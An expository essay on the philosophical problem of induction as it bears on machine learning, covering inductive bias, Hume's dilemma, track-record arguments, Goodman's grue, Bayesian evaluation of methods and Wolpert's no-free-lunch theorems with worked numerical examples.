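# How a learning machine can choose a way of generalising that its own experience cannot test

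## Why data alone do not tell a learner how to generalise

In machine learning, a program forms its own rules from examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a spam filter. A user marks old e-mails as spam or not spam, and the program looks for words that tell the two groups apart. The filter is useful only if it also works on e-mails that nobody has marked. This step from examples to new cases is called generalisation. Philosophers call it induction, and they had argued about it for centuries before anyone built a machine to do it.

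Many rules agree on all the examples and disagree about new cases, so the examples cannot settle which rule to use. Knowing which way of generalising has worked best so far does not settle it either, because past success is only more experience, and the cases the machine meets next may not resemble earlier ones. The problem is how a machine could choose well among ways of generalising when its own experience cannot test them.

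### The basic terms

A learner is a machine or program that predicts unseen cases from seen ones. The seen cases are its training data, usually a list of instances, each with its correct label. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of mangoes at a market in Groningen. Each instance is a pair of numbers for colour and softness, and the label records whether the mango was good. A hypothesis is a rule that labels every possible instance. For mangoes, it can be drawn as a region on a chart of colour against softness, with every fruit inside the region labelled good. A generalisation method, or "method" for short, is a rule for using data to predict cases outside the data, often by picking a hypothesis.

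Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to others that fit the data equally well. It may rule out some hypotheses from the start, or keep them all and rank them. In a 1995 survey of how learners select their biases, Gordon and desJardins trace the usual definition to Tom Mitchell's 1980 work. "Bias" in this sense does not imply unfairness. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) review the word's several senses and list this one among the biases that any inference beyond the data needs.

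Animals have such biases too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David retell an experiment in which B. F. Skinner fed caged pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and each bird came to repeat the movement it had happened to be making when food arrived. Rats are more selective about what they associate. They learn to avoid a food whose taste or smell came before nausea, but in John Garcia's experiments they did not learn to connect a sound with nausea, or to avoid a food that was repeatedly followed by an electric shock. This bias protects rats from the pigeons' mistake, but it also kept them from learning a real pattern in Garcia's laboratory, where the shock did follow the food.

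Some learners hold their bias as numbers. A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it has any data. Bayes' rule says how data should change them: multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis h by the probability that h gave to the data D, then rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to the observed labels, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two hypotheses both predicted every observed label with certainty, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Among hypotheses that predict with certainty, the data therefore rule out those that got a label wrong, and the prior ranks the rest.

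Most of the theory assumes that cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every case, seen or unseen, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a designer can hold back part of the data, train the learner on the rest, and use its error on the held-out part to estimate its error on new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues rightly borrow a phrase from philosophers when they call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. A user cares about the cases of use, meaning the cases on which somebody will rely on the predictions, whether or not those cases resemble the data. Experience is representative if error on it estimates error on the cases of use, and anyone who assumes that cases are i.i.d. is stipulating that it does.

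### Two rules that fit the same observations

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example whose possibilities can be counted. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Most people would say 0, on the strength of the rule f(x) = x. But here is another rule:

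f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19.

"Modulo 19" means that only the remainder after division by 19 counts, much as a clock starts again after 12. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the cubic returns x, which also fits the observations. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 19 × 19 = 361 gives 9. The cubic therefore predicts 9 where the other rule predicts 0, although both rules fit every observation.

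Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and each could have any of nineteen outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion) give f(0) = 0, and equally many give each of the other eighteen values, including 9. A learner whose prior gave every function the same probability would therefore assign 1/19 to each value of f(0) after seeing the data, just as it did before.

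Holding out data for a test does not help the learner. If it trained on 4 and 8 and kept 11 for the test, both rules would pass. The two rules disagree at all sixteen unseen inputs, so one more observation at any of these except 0 would refute at least one rule. But 19^15 functions would still fit the data, divided equally among the possible values of f(0).

Restricting the learner to polynomials of degree at most three leaves the prediction at 0 as open as before. The restriction is very strong, since it allows only 19^4 = 130,321 rules. Those that fit the data are x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c running from 0 to 18. At 0 they predict 9c modulo 19, which takes every value from 0 to 18 exactly once as c varies.

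Singling out one rule that fits the data requires a narrower restriction, such as allowing only straight lines. There are 19² = 361 of these, with the form ax + b, and just one passes through the three points. Learning theory shows that, under the i.i.d. assumption, a rule from a small family will probably do about as well on new cases as on the training data. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, including the cubic that predicts 9. If the true function is f(x) = x, the lines do well and the cubic family does badly, and the opposite holds if the true function is that cubic.

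Ebtekar and colleagues built the second family after looking at the data, and they admit that this may feel like cheating. But someone who had chosen that family beforehand would have the same mathematical guarantee as someone who had chosen lines. The feeling that no sensible person would have chosen it is an inductive bias, and it did not come from the three observations. A preference for low-degree polynomials is not always safe either. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is disastrous for learning the rule "round down to the nearest ten", which is easy to describe.

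Trained systems show a milder version of this problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, describes models that are similarly accurate on validation data but differ substantially on data from another distribution. Even copies of one model can differ in this way if they are trained from different random seeds.

### Hume's dilemma

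David Hume asked what reasoning leads us from the fact that bread has nourished us to the expectation that the next loaf will. The inference needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's argument, first published in 1739, as a dilemma. Any argument for the principle must rely either on logic alone or on experience. Logic alone can prove only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. The argument from experience would be that the principle has held so far and will therefore continue to hold, but this takes for granted the principle itself, which is what Hume called "the very point in question".

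Some defenders of induction appeal to a broader fact about the world, for instance that universal regularities govern it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports the sceptic's reply that only induction, or something like it, could establish such a fact. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction and holds that its enormous practical success has done nothing to resolve the philosophical problem.

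Hume thought that people generalise out of custom: after feeling heat from many flames, they expect heat from the next one. He did not advise them to stop. Scholars still dispute whether he meant to condemn induction as unjustified or only to describe how the mind does it. This dispute matters less to a designer than the fact that past observations alone do not determine what to expect next, because a machine has no custom until somebody supplies one.

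Even if we granted the Uniformity Principle, it would not tell a learner how to generalise. Both rules in the 19-number example extend a pattern from the seen inputs to the unseen ones, but they extend different patterns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, credit this point to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He held that even if we were assured that induction is justified, we would not know how to do it, because past data always contain several patterns that lead to inconsistent predictions.

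### Choosing a hypothesis and choosing a method

The older philosophical question was whether observations that confirm a given rule justify us in accepting it. *Machine learning and the foundations of inductive inference* (1993) argues that learning machines raise a more fundamental question. The data confirm many rules to some degree, so how can a machine narrow them down to those that will probably do well on future cases?

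A method is a way of generalising, and even tiny problems can have more methods than hypotheses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, going only by earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. A method must include a guess for each of the seven possible pasts (no mornings yet, one tasty, one not, and so on), so there are 2^7 = 128 methods. One is to expect more of the same. Another is to expect good oatmeal after two bad days, and a third is to guess "tasty" whatever has happened.

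Choosing among methods for predicting events is a meta-level problem, and it is harder than the object-level problem of predicting events with a given method. In ordinary machine learning, the learner already has a method and uses it to choose a hypothesis. For example, the method "take the polynomial of lowest degree that fits" returns f(x) = x for the three observations.

At the meta level, the data are track records, which list each method's past predictions and their outcomes. A learner that uses track records to pick a method is again going beyond its data, and it needs a rule for doing so. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object similarly to an attempt to settle a dispute over priors by averaging over all possible priors, because the same worry arises again one level up. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this for machines that learn how to learn.

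Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that many standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data. The model is the family of hypotheses to search. The user has to supply it, and choosing a model is choosing a bias, so these algorithms only seem to avoid the difficulty.

Suppose a robot learned to sort berries in a valley where every edible berry is red and grows on the south slope, while every inedible berry is blue and grows on the north slope. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen: "red berries are edible" and "south-slope berries are edible". Choosing between them is an object-level question. The robot could reach the first by a method that looks first for a rule based on appearance, and the second by a method that looks first for a rule based on location. Suppose also that it sorted mushrooms and nuts before berries, and that appearance was the better guide both times. Whether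 that track record should count when it sorts berries is a meta-level question.

### Two ways in which experience can fail to test a method

Now the robot goes to work in a second valley, where berries of both colours grow on both slopes. It picks up a red berry on the north slope. The colour rule classifies the berry as edible, and the slope rule classifies it as inedible. No red berries grew on the north slope of the training valley, so even ten thousand more berries from there would fit both rules equally well. Experience can fail to test a method because it contains no cases like those the method will be used on.

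Experience can also include the right kind of case but in a biased selection. Suppose pickers in the second valley send the robot berries to learn from, including red ones from the north slope, but taste each red north-slope berry first and throw away any that are bad. The robot's record now covers the disputed kind of berry, and on that kind "red" is always right and "south slope" is always wrong, though perhaps half of the red berries growing on the north slope are poisonous. This is worse than a tie, because the pickers' tasting has made the record strongly favour one rule. More berries from the same pickers would only make the robot more confident in that rule.

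In image recognition, *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) draws a closely related distinction between two ways that the training distribution p can differ from the test distribution q. Diversity shift comes from features z that occur in only one of the two, so that p(z) × q(z) = 0. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the labels, so that p(y | z) differs from q(y | z) for some label y. The paper's example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where colour correlates strongly with the label in training and the correlation reverses in testing. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) counts uneven sampling of features as a further kind of shift.

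How the two kinds of shift apply to the berries depends on what counts as a feature. If the feature is the pair "red and north slope", the change is diversity shift, because that pair is new in the second valley. If the feature is "south slope" alone, the change is correlation shift, because south slopes occur in both valleys but their link with edibility changes. So the two ways of failing are best told apart by looking at whole cases and asking whether the learner's experience includes any like those it will meet in use and, if so, how they came to be included.

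A remedy for one kind of shift may not help with the other. Ye and colleagues tested sixteen algorithms, most of them designed for shifted data, on image sets dominated by one shift or the other. Their baseline picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, and most of the specialised algorithms beat it on at most one of the two groups of image sets. On the four sets dominated by diversity shift, the baseline averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy and the best other algorithm averaged 71.1. People also cannot always see that a shift is there. ImageNet-V2 is a variant of the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the difference between them is, in the paper's words, "virtually imperceptible". Yet networks trained on the original fail to generalise satisfactorily to the variant, and Ye and colleagues measured a non-trivial correlation shift between the two.

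## Past success as evidence for a method

The designer of the berry robot might reply that the robot should keep the method that did better on mushrooms and nuts. People choose doctors and weather forecasts in this way. Wesley Salmon (1966), in *The Problem of Induction*, thought the most natural answer to why we accept the methods of science was that they have given us technology, understanding and impressive predictions, and that no other method has a comparable record.

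### The argument from past success

Written out in full, the argument has three lines:

1. In most of the cases checked so far, method M predicted correctly.
2. Whatever has been true of most checked cases will probably be true of the next one.
3. So M will probably predict correctly in the next case.

Anyone can check line 1 against the track record, but line 2 is itself a generalisation method and does not come from the record. If M is a formula for forecasting rain, someone who argues this way is judging the formula by a different method, and their verdict is only as good as that method. But if M is the rule on line 2, they are using M to judge itself.

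The philosopher Max Black defended even this use of the argument. In the version Salmon discusses, the rule, here called extrapolation, goes from "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B" to "the next A will probably be B". Black applied the rule to its own past uses, arguing that extrapolation from true premises has usually led to true conclusions, so it will probably do so next time.

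An ordinary circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. For about two thousand years, for example, mathematicians offered proofs of Euclid's fifth postulate that relied on an unstated assumption equivalent to it. Black pointed out that his own argument is not circular in this way, because its only premise is about the past. Salmon agreed, and distinguished premise-circular arguments, which assume their conclusion, from rule-circular arguments, which use a rule to conclude that the same rule is a good one.

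Salmon thought that rule-circular arguments beg the question just as badly, and he used the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which argues from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P", to show why. Suppose our premises are "if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black" and "coal is black". By affirming the consequent, we can conclude that affirming the consequent is valid. Both premises are true (the "if" statement counts as true in standard logic because its first half is false), and neither asserts the conclusion, yet the argument gives us no reason to accept the fallacy.

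He also imagined a crystal gazer who looks into his ball to find out whether crystal gazing will work, and sees that it will. If we object that the gazer's predictions have usually failed, he can answer that we are judging his method by ours, that he can equally judge ours by his, and that he sees in the ball a run of bad luck ahead for science.

### Levels, and a rule that expects the opposite

Brian Skyrms's textbook *Choice and Chance* (1966) considers whether sorting arguments into levels would remove the circle. Level-1 arguments are about things and events, such as berries, and arguments at each higher level are about how well those one level down have done. Each level has its own rule, so someone who defends the level-1 rule by its past success is using the level-2 rule, and no rule is used in its own defence. But the level-2 rule then needs a defence from level 3, and so on without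 end.

Another difficulty is that the same series of defences can be given for counter-induction, a rule most people would think absurd. Counter-induction reverses extrapolation, so if most As so far have been B, someone following it expects the next A not to be B.

| Level | Extrapolation | Counter-induction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most red berries so far were edible, so the next one will be edible. | Most red berries so far were edible, so the next one will be inedible. |
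| 2 | Most level-1 extrapolations were right, so the next one will be right. | Most level-1 counter-inductions were wrong, so the next one will be right. |
| 3 | Most level-2 extrapolations were right, so the next one will be right. | Most level-2 counter-inductions were wrong, so the next one will be right. |

When there are only two possible outcomes, extrapolation succeeds exactly where counter-induction fails, so a long run of successes for extrapolation is also a long run of failures for counter-induction. A believer in counter-induction takes those failures as a sign that it will succeed next time.

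A rule can fail this kind of self-test, but the test never favours one of these two rules over the other. If patterns have usually broken down in the past, extrapolation has a bad record, and anyone who extrapolates from that record will expect it to fail again. Counter-induction has a good record, so anyone who applies counter-induction to that record will expect it to fail next time. Both rules therefore fail the test in a disorderly history, and both pass it in an orderly one. A similar problem arises in machine learning when we compare cross-validation, which chooses the method with the lowest error on held-back data, with a rule that chooses the method with the highest error.

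### The exchange between Black and Salmon

Black did not think this parallel defeated his argument. Salmon reports that Black would allow a self-supporting argument only for a rule that we have no independent reason to reject, and that he thought we do have such a reason to reject counter-induction.

One fault of counter-induction is that it can make contradictory predictions. Suppose someone has drawn ten red, ten blue and ten green marbles from a bag. Most were not red, so by counter-induction the next will be red. But most were not blue and most were not green, so the next will also be blue and green. Someone could avoid this fault by using the rule only where there are two possible outcomes, as in the berry example.

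Salmon asked whether the self-supporting argument for counter-induction would have been a good one if nobody had noticed anything wrong with counter-induction. He also asked whether ordinary induction might have a fault that most of us have not noticed yet.

Black said that his argument does not answer Hume, and that anyone who condemns all inductive arguments will condemn this one too. His claim was about degrees of support. Someone who already has some reason to trust a rule might investigate its past uses and find that it is much better than they had thought, or that it is worse. Salmon argued that self-support cannot provide the initial trust, and he was not convinced that Black had found a satisfactory starting place. He did not try to settle whether existing trust can grow in the way Black described.

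That seems right. If the designer of a learning machine already has good reason to trust extrapolation in some domain, they can use it to study how well extrapolation works there, but a favourable result can't settle whether to trust it in the first place, because the study relies on it. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, has since tried to avoid this circle with a mathematical argument for following whichever methods have predicted best.

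### Can a circular argument still give knowledge?

Some philosophers accept that the argument is rule-circular but deny that this ruins it. They are externalists about justification, who think a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of. On their view, if extrapolation is reliable, someone who extrapolates from its past successes to its general reliability gains a justified belief, even without knowing beforehand that the rule is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this defence to James Van Cleve, among others.

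David Papineau, in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, supports a theory of this kind by asking why people want knowledge. They want to avoid false beliefs, and to do so they need processes that usually produce true ones. They cannot pick out their false beliefs and discard them, because to believe something is already to take it as true. Papineau therefore identifies knowledge with true belief that comes from a reliable process. On this view, people can know by sight that there is a table in front of them without knowing anything about how sight works. They also don't need certainty, since a process that would mislead them in a very different world may never mislead them in this one.

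Papineau admits that the inductive argument for induction will not persuade a sceptic or a believer in counter-induction. The argument is "not supposed to do very much", in a phrase quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its defenders value it as a check that our beliefs about induction are consistent with our use of it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes two further worries. If you have a reason to distrust a source, you cannot remove that reason with an argument that relies on the source. And if you simply don't know whether the source is reliable, the externalist account seems to let you find out too easily.

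This defence does little to help a designer choose between two methods. If either method is reliable, its users may be able to gain knowledge by a circular argument, but the designer wants to know which one is reliable. Papineau's own standard also requires more than a good record. He points out that people cannot foresee exactly when they will use a process, so they have to aim for one that gives true beliefs in all the circumstances that their present information leaves open. If the robot may be sent to a second valley, its method has to be reliable there as well as in the first.

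Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, defends a kind of circular reasoning for a different reason. When we ask whether to trust our brains, we have only our brains to think with. Someone who decided to trust a computer program instead would still be using a brain to decide. He concludes that we should examine our methods with the best ones we have, change any that turn out badly, and then examine them again with the improved ones.

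He does not accept every circular argument. For example, a sheet of paper might contain two sentences, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nobody could learn the mass of helium this way, because nothing about helium influenced what was written. He thinks brains are different because natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that expected an event to be less likely the more often it had happened. He adds that selection fitted our brains for life on the savanna and not for mathematics.

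Yudkowsky concedes that Bayes' rule does not by itself solve the problem of induction, and that no argument could persuade a listener who did not already reason somewhat as we do. He also relies on common sense to tell a useful loop of reasoning from an empty one. His advice is hard to refuse, because nobody has anything else to reason with, but following it cannot reveal a fault that does not show up in the available evidence. If the robot re-examines its colour rule using only berries from the first valley, the rule will look perfect every time.

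### Measuring what a record shows

A learner that accepts Bayes' rule can use it to work out how much a track record should change its preference between two methods. For two hypotheses, it multiplies the odds of the first against the second by the ratio of the data's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

Suppose that methods A and B made identical predictions in 1,000 past cases. That record is equally probable whether A or B is usually right when they disagree, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the two hypotheses don't change. If 950 of the predictions were correct, the learner may have reason to trust both methods where they agree, but the record gives it no reason to prefer either one when they first disagree.

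Now suppose that they have also disagreed in 10 cases, each with two possible outcomes, so that exactly one method was right each time. A was right in 8 of them. Let one hypothesis be that A is right in 80% of disagreements, and let its mirror image be that A is right in only 20%. If the cases are independent, the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to this record is

(0.8^8 × 0.2^2) / (0.2^8 × 0.8^2) = (0.8 / 0.2)^6 = 4^6 = 4,096.

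A learner that began with even odds between these two hypotheses should now favour the first by 4,096 to 1. One that began at a million to one against the first should still favour the second by about 244 to 1.

The result also depends on which hypotheses the learner compares. The same record favours "80%" by only about 7 to 1 over the hypothesis that A and B are each right in half of their disagreements. So the ten cases are very strong evidence that A is not much worse than B, but much weaker evidence that A is better.

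A learner can also begin by treating all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It can then use Laplace's rule of succession, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a consequence of Bayes' rule. After 8 successes in 10 cases, the probability that A will be right in the next disagreement is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%.

All of these calculations assume that A's success rate stays the same. Another hypothesis is that A is right in 80% of disagreements until today and in 20% afterwards. This hypothesis and the hypothesis of a steady 80% give the ten past cases the same probability, so the record cannot change the odds between them. If the learner began with even odds, its probability that A will be right tomorrow is 50% both before and after the ten cases. If it began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the steady rate, that probability is 79.4% both before and after.

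The online essay *Justifying Induction* argues that a sunrise tomorrow would raise the probability that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days, because that hypothesis makes tomorrow's sunrise certain. A reader replied that "the sun will rise tomorrow and then never again" makes it equally certain, so its probability rises by the same factor. The essay's author answered that one more sunrise would refute this rival. That is true, but the extra sunrise would not refute a rival that puts the last sunrise a day later. In the same way, if A wins tomorrow's disagreement, the odds move 4 to 1 in favour of the steady rate over a change today, but the odds between the steady rate and a change next week stay the same.

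### Goodman's "grue" and the choice of methods

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how general this problem is. An object is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. We expect emeralds first seen after t to be green if we extrapolate from "green", but blue if we extrapolate from "grue".

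We can do the same with methods. Say that A "scores" in a disagreement if A is right and the case comes before midnight tonight, or if A is wrong and the case comes later. A has been right in eight of the ten cases so far, so it has also scored in eight. If we extrapolate from "right", we predict that A will usually be right tomorrow, but if we extrapolate from "scores", we predict that it will usually be wrong. Unless something restricts the words we apply it to, extrapolation leads to contradictory predictions, much as counter-induction did with the marbles.

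One objection is that "scores" is an artificial word because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied to the same objection about colours that which words need a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who started with "scores" and its opposite, "misses", would have to mention midnight to define "right", because A is right if it scores before midnight or misses after it.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words such as "green" because people have used them in many past predictions, while they have hardly ever used "grue". This is a plausible account of how people choose, but it cannot justify relying on track records because it relies on the track record of words.

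The change could also depend on any difference besides time between the recorded cases and the cases where the method is used. For example, a record from the first valley fits the hypothesis that A is right in 80% of disagreements there and 20% in the second valley just as well as it fits the hypothesis that A is right in 80% in both. Such a hypothesis is not always far-fetched, since two valleys may really differ.

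### When a track record carries weight

Sometimes a learner knows enough to expect a past pattern to change. In the discussion of *Justifying Induction*, one contributor describes an urn that we know contains five white and five red balls. Each white ball we remove makes the next one less likely to be white. Similarly, suppose we know that A and B disagree on twenty questions and that each is right on ten. If A is right on eight of the first ten, it will be right on exactly two of the last ten, so "80% so far and 20% afterwards" is the correct hypothesis.

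Counting successes alone can mislead in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That record is no reason to expect the same on the next birthday. *Justifying Induction* considers the claim that every human being is less than ten feet tall. A person who is 9 feet 11 inches tall fits the claim, but meeting one should make us more inclined to think that a ten-foot person exists. Similarly, a method that keeps succeeding by ever narrower margins may deserve less trust after each success.

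The count is enough if the cases are exchangeable for the learner, meaning that changing their order would not change the probability the learner gives to the whole sequence. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, the learner is in effect treating the cases as independent draws with a fixed but unknown success rate. The hypothesis that A's rate falls from 80% to 20% tonight breaks this condition, because it gives "right today, wrong tomorrow" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and "wrong today, right tomorrow" a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A learner that treats past and future disagreements as exchangeable has therefore ruled out such a change before looking at the record.

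Random sampling can justify that assumption. If we draw test cases at random from all the cases on which we will use the methods, we learn nothing from the order of the draws. Donald Williams and later David Stove hoped to justify induction in general from the mathematics of sampling, because most large samples closely match the populations they come from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, several critics replied that the argument is valid only for a random sample. Ian Hacking objected that a procedure can be right most of the time without its result being credible on each occasion. There is also a practical obstacle for a learner that will work in the future, since a sample drawn today cannot include next year's cases.

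Knowledge of why a method works can help where sampling cannot. John Norton argues that good inductive inferences rest on facts about their particular subject, not on a universal rule. On this view, A's past success supports its future use if we know something about berries that explains the success and will still hold in the second valley. We presumably learned that fact by induction too, so it needs support from further facts. Norton thinks this chain ends harmlessly, while others think it leads back to scepticism. His view at least lets a designer replace the vague question of whether the future will resemble the past with a definite one about berries, which somebody may be able to investigate.

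The outcomes in the record must also come from a source other than the method. Jonathan Vogel's example is a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. She soon has a long list of successes, but she would have the same list if the gauge were stuck. A machine that labels its own test cases can build a worthless record in the same way.

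The number of methods compared also matters. A method that guesses at random between two outcomes has a 5.5% chance of being right at least 8 times out of 10, so about 55 out of 1,000 such methods would be expected to do that well. If a designer picks one of them after seeing the results, its record is no reason to expect it to beat chance on the next ten cases.

The berry robot's successes with mushrooms and nuts give it a reason to judge berries by appearance if whatever made appearance the better guide to those foods also applies to berries in the second valley. A botanist might know whether it does, but the robot cannot find out by counting its two earlier successes.

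## No-free-lunch theorems for learners and for learning to learn

The no-free-lunch theorems show that nobody can prove one way of generalising makes fewer errors on unseen cases than another without assuming something about the world. A designer who knows no botany therefore cannot rely on mathematics alone to choose how a machine should generalise about berries. David Wolpert proved the first of these theorems for machine learning in the 1990s.

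### Error outside the training data

A program that only memorised its training data would score perfectly on a test made of the same cases. To measure generalisation alone, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) uses off-training-set error, which is the error on cases the learner has not seen.

In the simplest setting there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and an unknown target function f gives each input its correct output. The learner sees some inputs with their outputs and settles on a hypothesis h. If π(x) is the probability of meeting input x, then

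off-training-set error = (sum of π(x) over unseen inputs where h(x) ≠ f(x)) / (sum of π(x) over all unseen inputs).

Learning theorists usually count seen inputs as well as unseen ones when they measure a learner's performance. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that this conflates the ability to recall old cases with the ability to predict new ones.

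His theorem assumes that all mistakes count equally, as when a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0. It also assumes that the learner's only information about the target comes from its data, and that the outputs in the data depend only on the target's values at the inputs seen. Under these assumptions, every method has the same average off-training-set error over all possible target functions, counting each function once. With two possible outputs, that average is ½, the same as guessing by coin toss.

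When there are two possible outputs and the data contain no errors, each target can be paired with another that has the same outputs on the training inputs and the opposite outputs on all unseen inputs. Both targets give the learner the same data, so it makes the same predictions, and each prediction on an unseen input is right for exactly one of them. If the learner's error on those inputs is 0.2 for one target, it is 0.8 for the other. The average within each pair is ½, so the average over all targets is also ½.

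Sterkenburg and Grünwald show the same pattern in their breakfast example, where someone guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Across the eight possible histories, each of the 128 methods makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. "Expect more of the same" and "always guess tasty" differ only in which histories they predict well.

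The result depends on how we count mistakes. In a working paper, Wolpert (1995) reports that some methods beat others on average under quadratic loss, which squares the distance between prediction and outcome. For example, if the outcome will be 0 or 1, someone who predicts ½ loses ¼ either way, while someone who predicts 1 loses either 0 or 1, which averages ½. This advantage comes from hedging, which a learner can do without having learned anything.

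### Does the theorem assume that all targets are equally probable?

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses a uniform distribution over targets as a tool for comparing methods, and denies that this assumes all targets are equally probable. He concludes that if one method does better than another on some targets, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest, and that this holds whichever targets are probable. Someone who does believe that all targets are equally probable must also expect all methods to do equally well, but that expectation is only as justified as the belief.

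Wolpert writes a method's expected performance as an inner product. For each target, he multiplies a number that depends only on the method by the probability of the target given the data, then adds up the products. A method does well if the targets that suit it are the probable ones, so someone who defends it by saying that real targets are not equally probable still has to say which ones are probable. Wolpert also repeats the comparison with priors in place of targets. Loosely speaking, there are as many priors under which method A beats method B as priors under which B beats A.

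Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the uniform distribution is far from neutral. Under it, an unseen case is equally likely to have either label however many examples the learner has seen, so averaging this way assumes that learning is impossible. They have the same worry about Wolpert's average over priors, and think it is up to him to justify his weights.

They prefer a weaker statement that needs no weights: every method that uses data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives a quantitative version. If a learner sees at most half of the possible instances, its expected error is at least a quarter in some situation where another learner would make no errors.

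The weaker statement is enough to rule out a purely mathematical reason to prefer one method everywhere. Wolpert's count goes further, but it makes all methods equally good bets only for someone who assigns equal probabilities, which nobody has to do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's own 1996 warning that he was not calling all algorithms equivalent in practice.

### Picking the method that did worst

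These results also cover rules for choosing among methods. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, picking the algorithm with the lowest error on data held back from training, while the other uses anti-cross-validation, picking the one with the highest error. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's procedure turns data into predictions by a definite rule, so it counts as a learning method under the theorem. Averaged over all targets, neither procedure does better.

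The smallest example has two inputs, one held out for the test and one for which somebody will rely on the prediction. The pool contains two methods, "always 0" and "always 1".

| Outcome in the test | Outcome in use | Cross-validation picks | Anti-cross-validation picks | Which pick is right in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always 0 | always 1 | cross-validation's |
| 0 | 1 | always 0 | always 1 | anti-cross-validation's |
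| 1 | 0 | always 1 | always 0 | anti-cross-validation's |
| 1 | 1 | always 1 | always 0 | cross-validation's |

Each rule picks the right method in two of the four cases. If the two outcomes match with probability p, cross-validation is right with probability p and its opposite with probability 1 − p. Preferring cross-validation therefore means assuming that p is greater than ½. The test cannot check this assumption, because it shows only one of the two outcomes.

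A longer test does not change the even split. With nine inputs held out and one in use, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings of outcomes. Cross-validation picks the right method in 512 of them, and anti-cross-validation does so in the other 512.

Wolpert also considers a pool of methods whose predictions depend on the data. The "majority" method predicts, for every unseen input, whichever output was more common in the training data, and the "anti-majority" method predicts the less common one. If the target is the same everywhere, cross-validation picks the majority method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. But if the target is 0 on every input the learner has seen and 1 on every other input, the majority method is right on all the held-back data and wrong on every unseen input. Cross-validation still picks it, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority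 method, which is right on every unseen input. Wolpert infers that under some priors anti-cross-validation does better than random guessing and cross-validation does worse.

He does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and he says that targets on which it wins are difficult to produce in practice. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He sees cross-validation as a formal version of scientific method, in which people prefer the theory that best fits data gathered after they formulated it. But this preference must correspond to a prior. Researchers argue about priors that favour smooth functions or short descriptions, but he says nobody debates this one or has formalised what it assumes about the relation between real problems and the algorithms in the pool. In the two-input example we can write the assumption as "p is greater than ½", but it is much harder to state for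 a pool of complicated algorithms.

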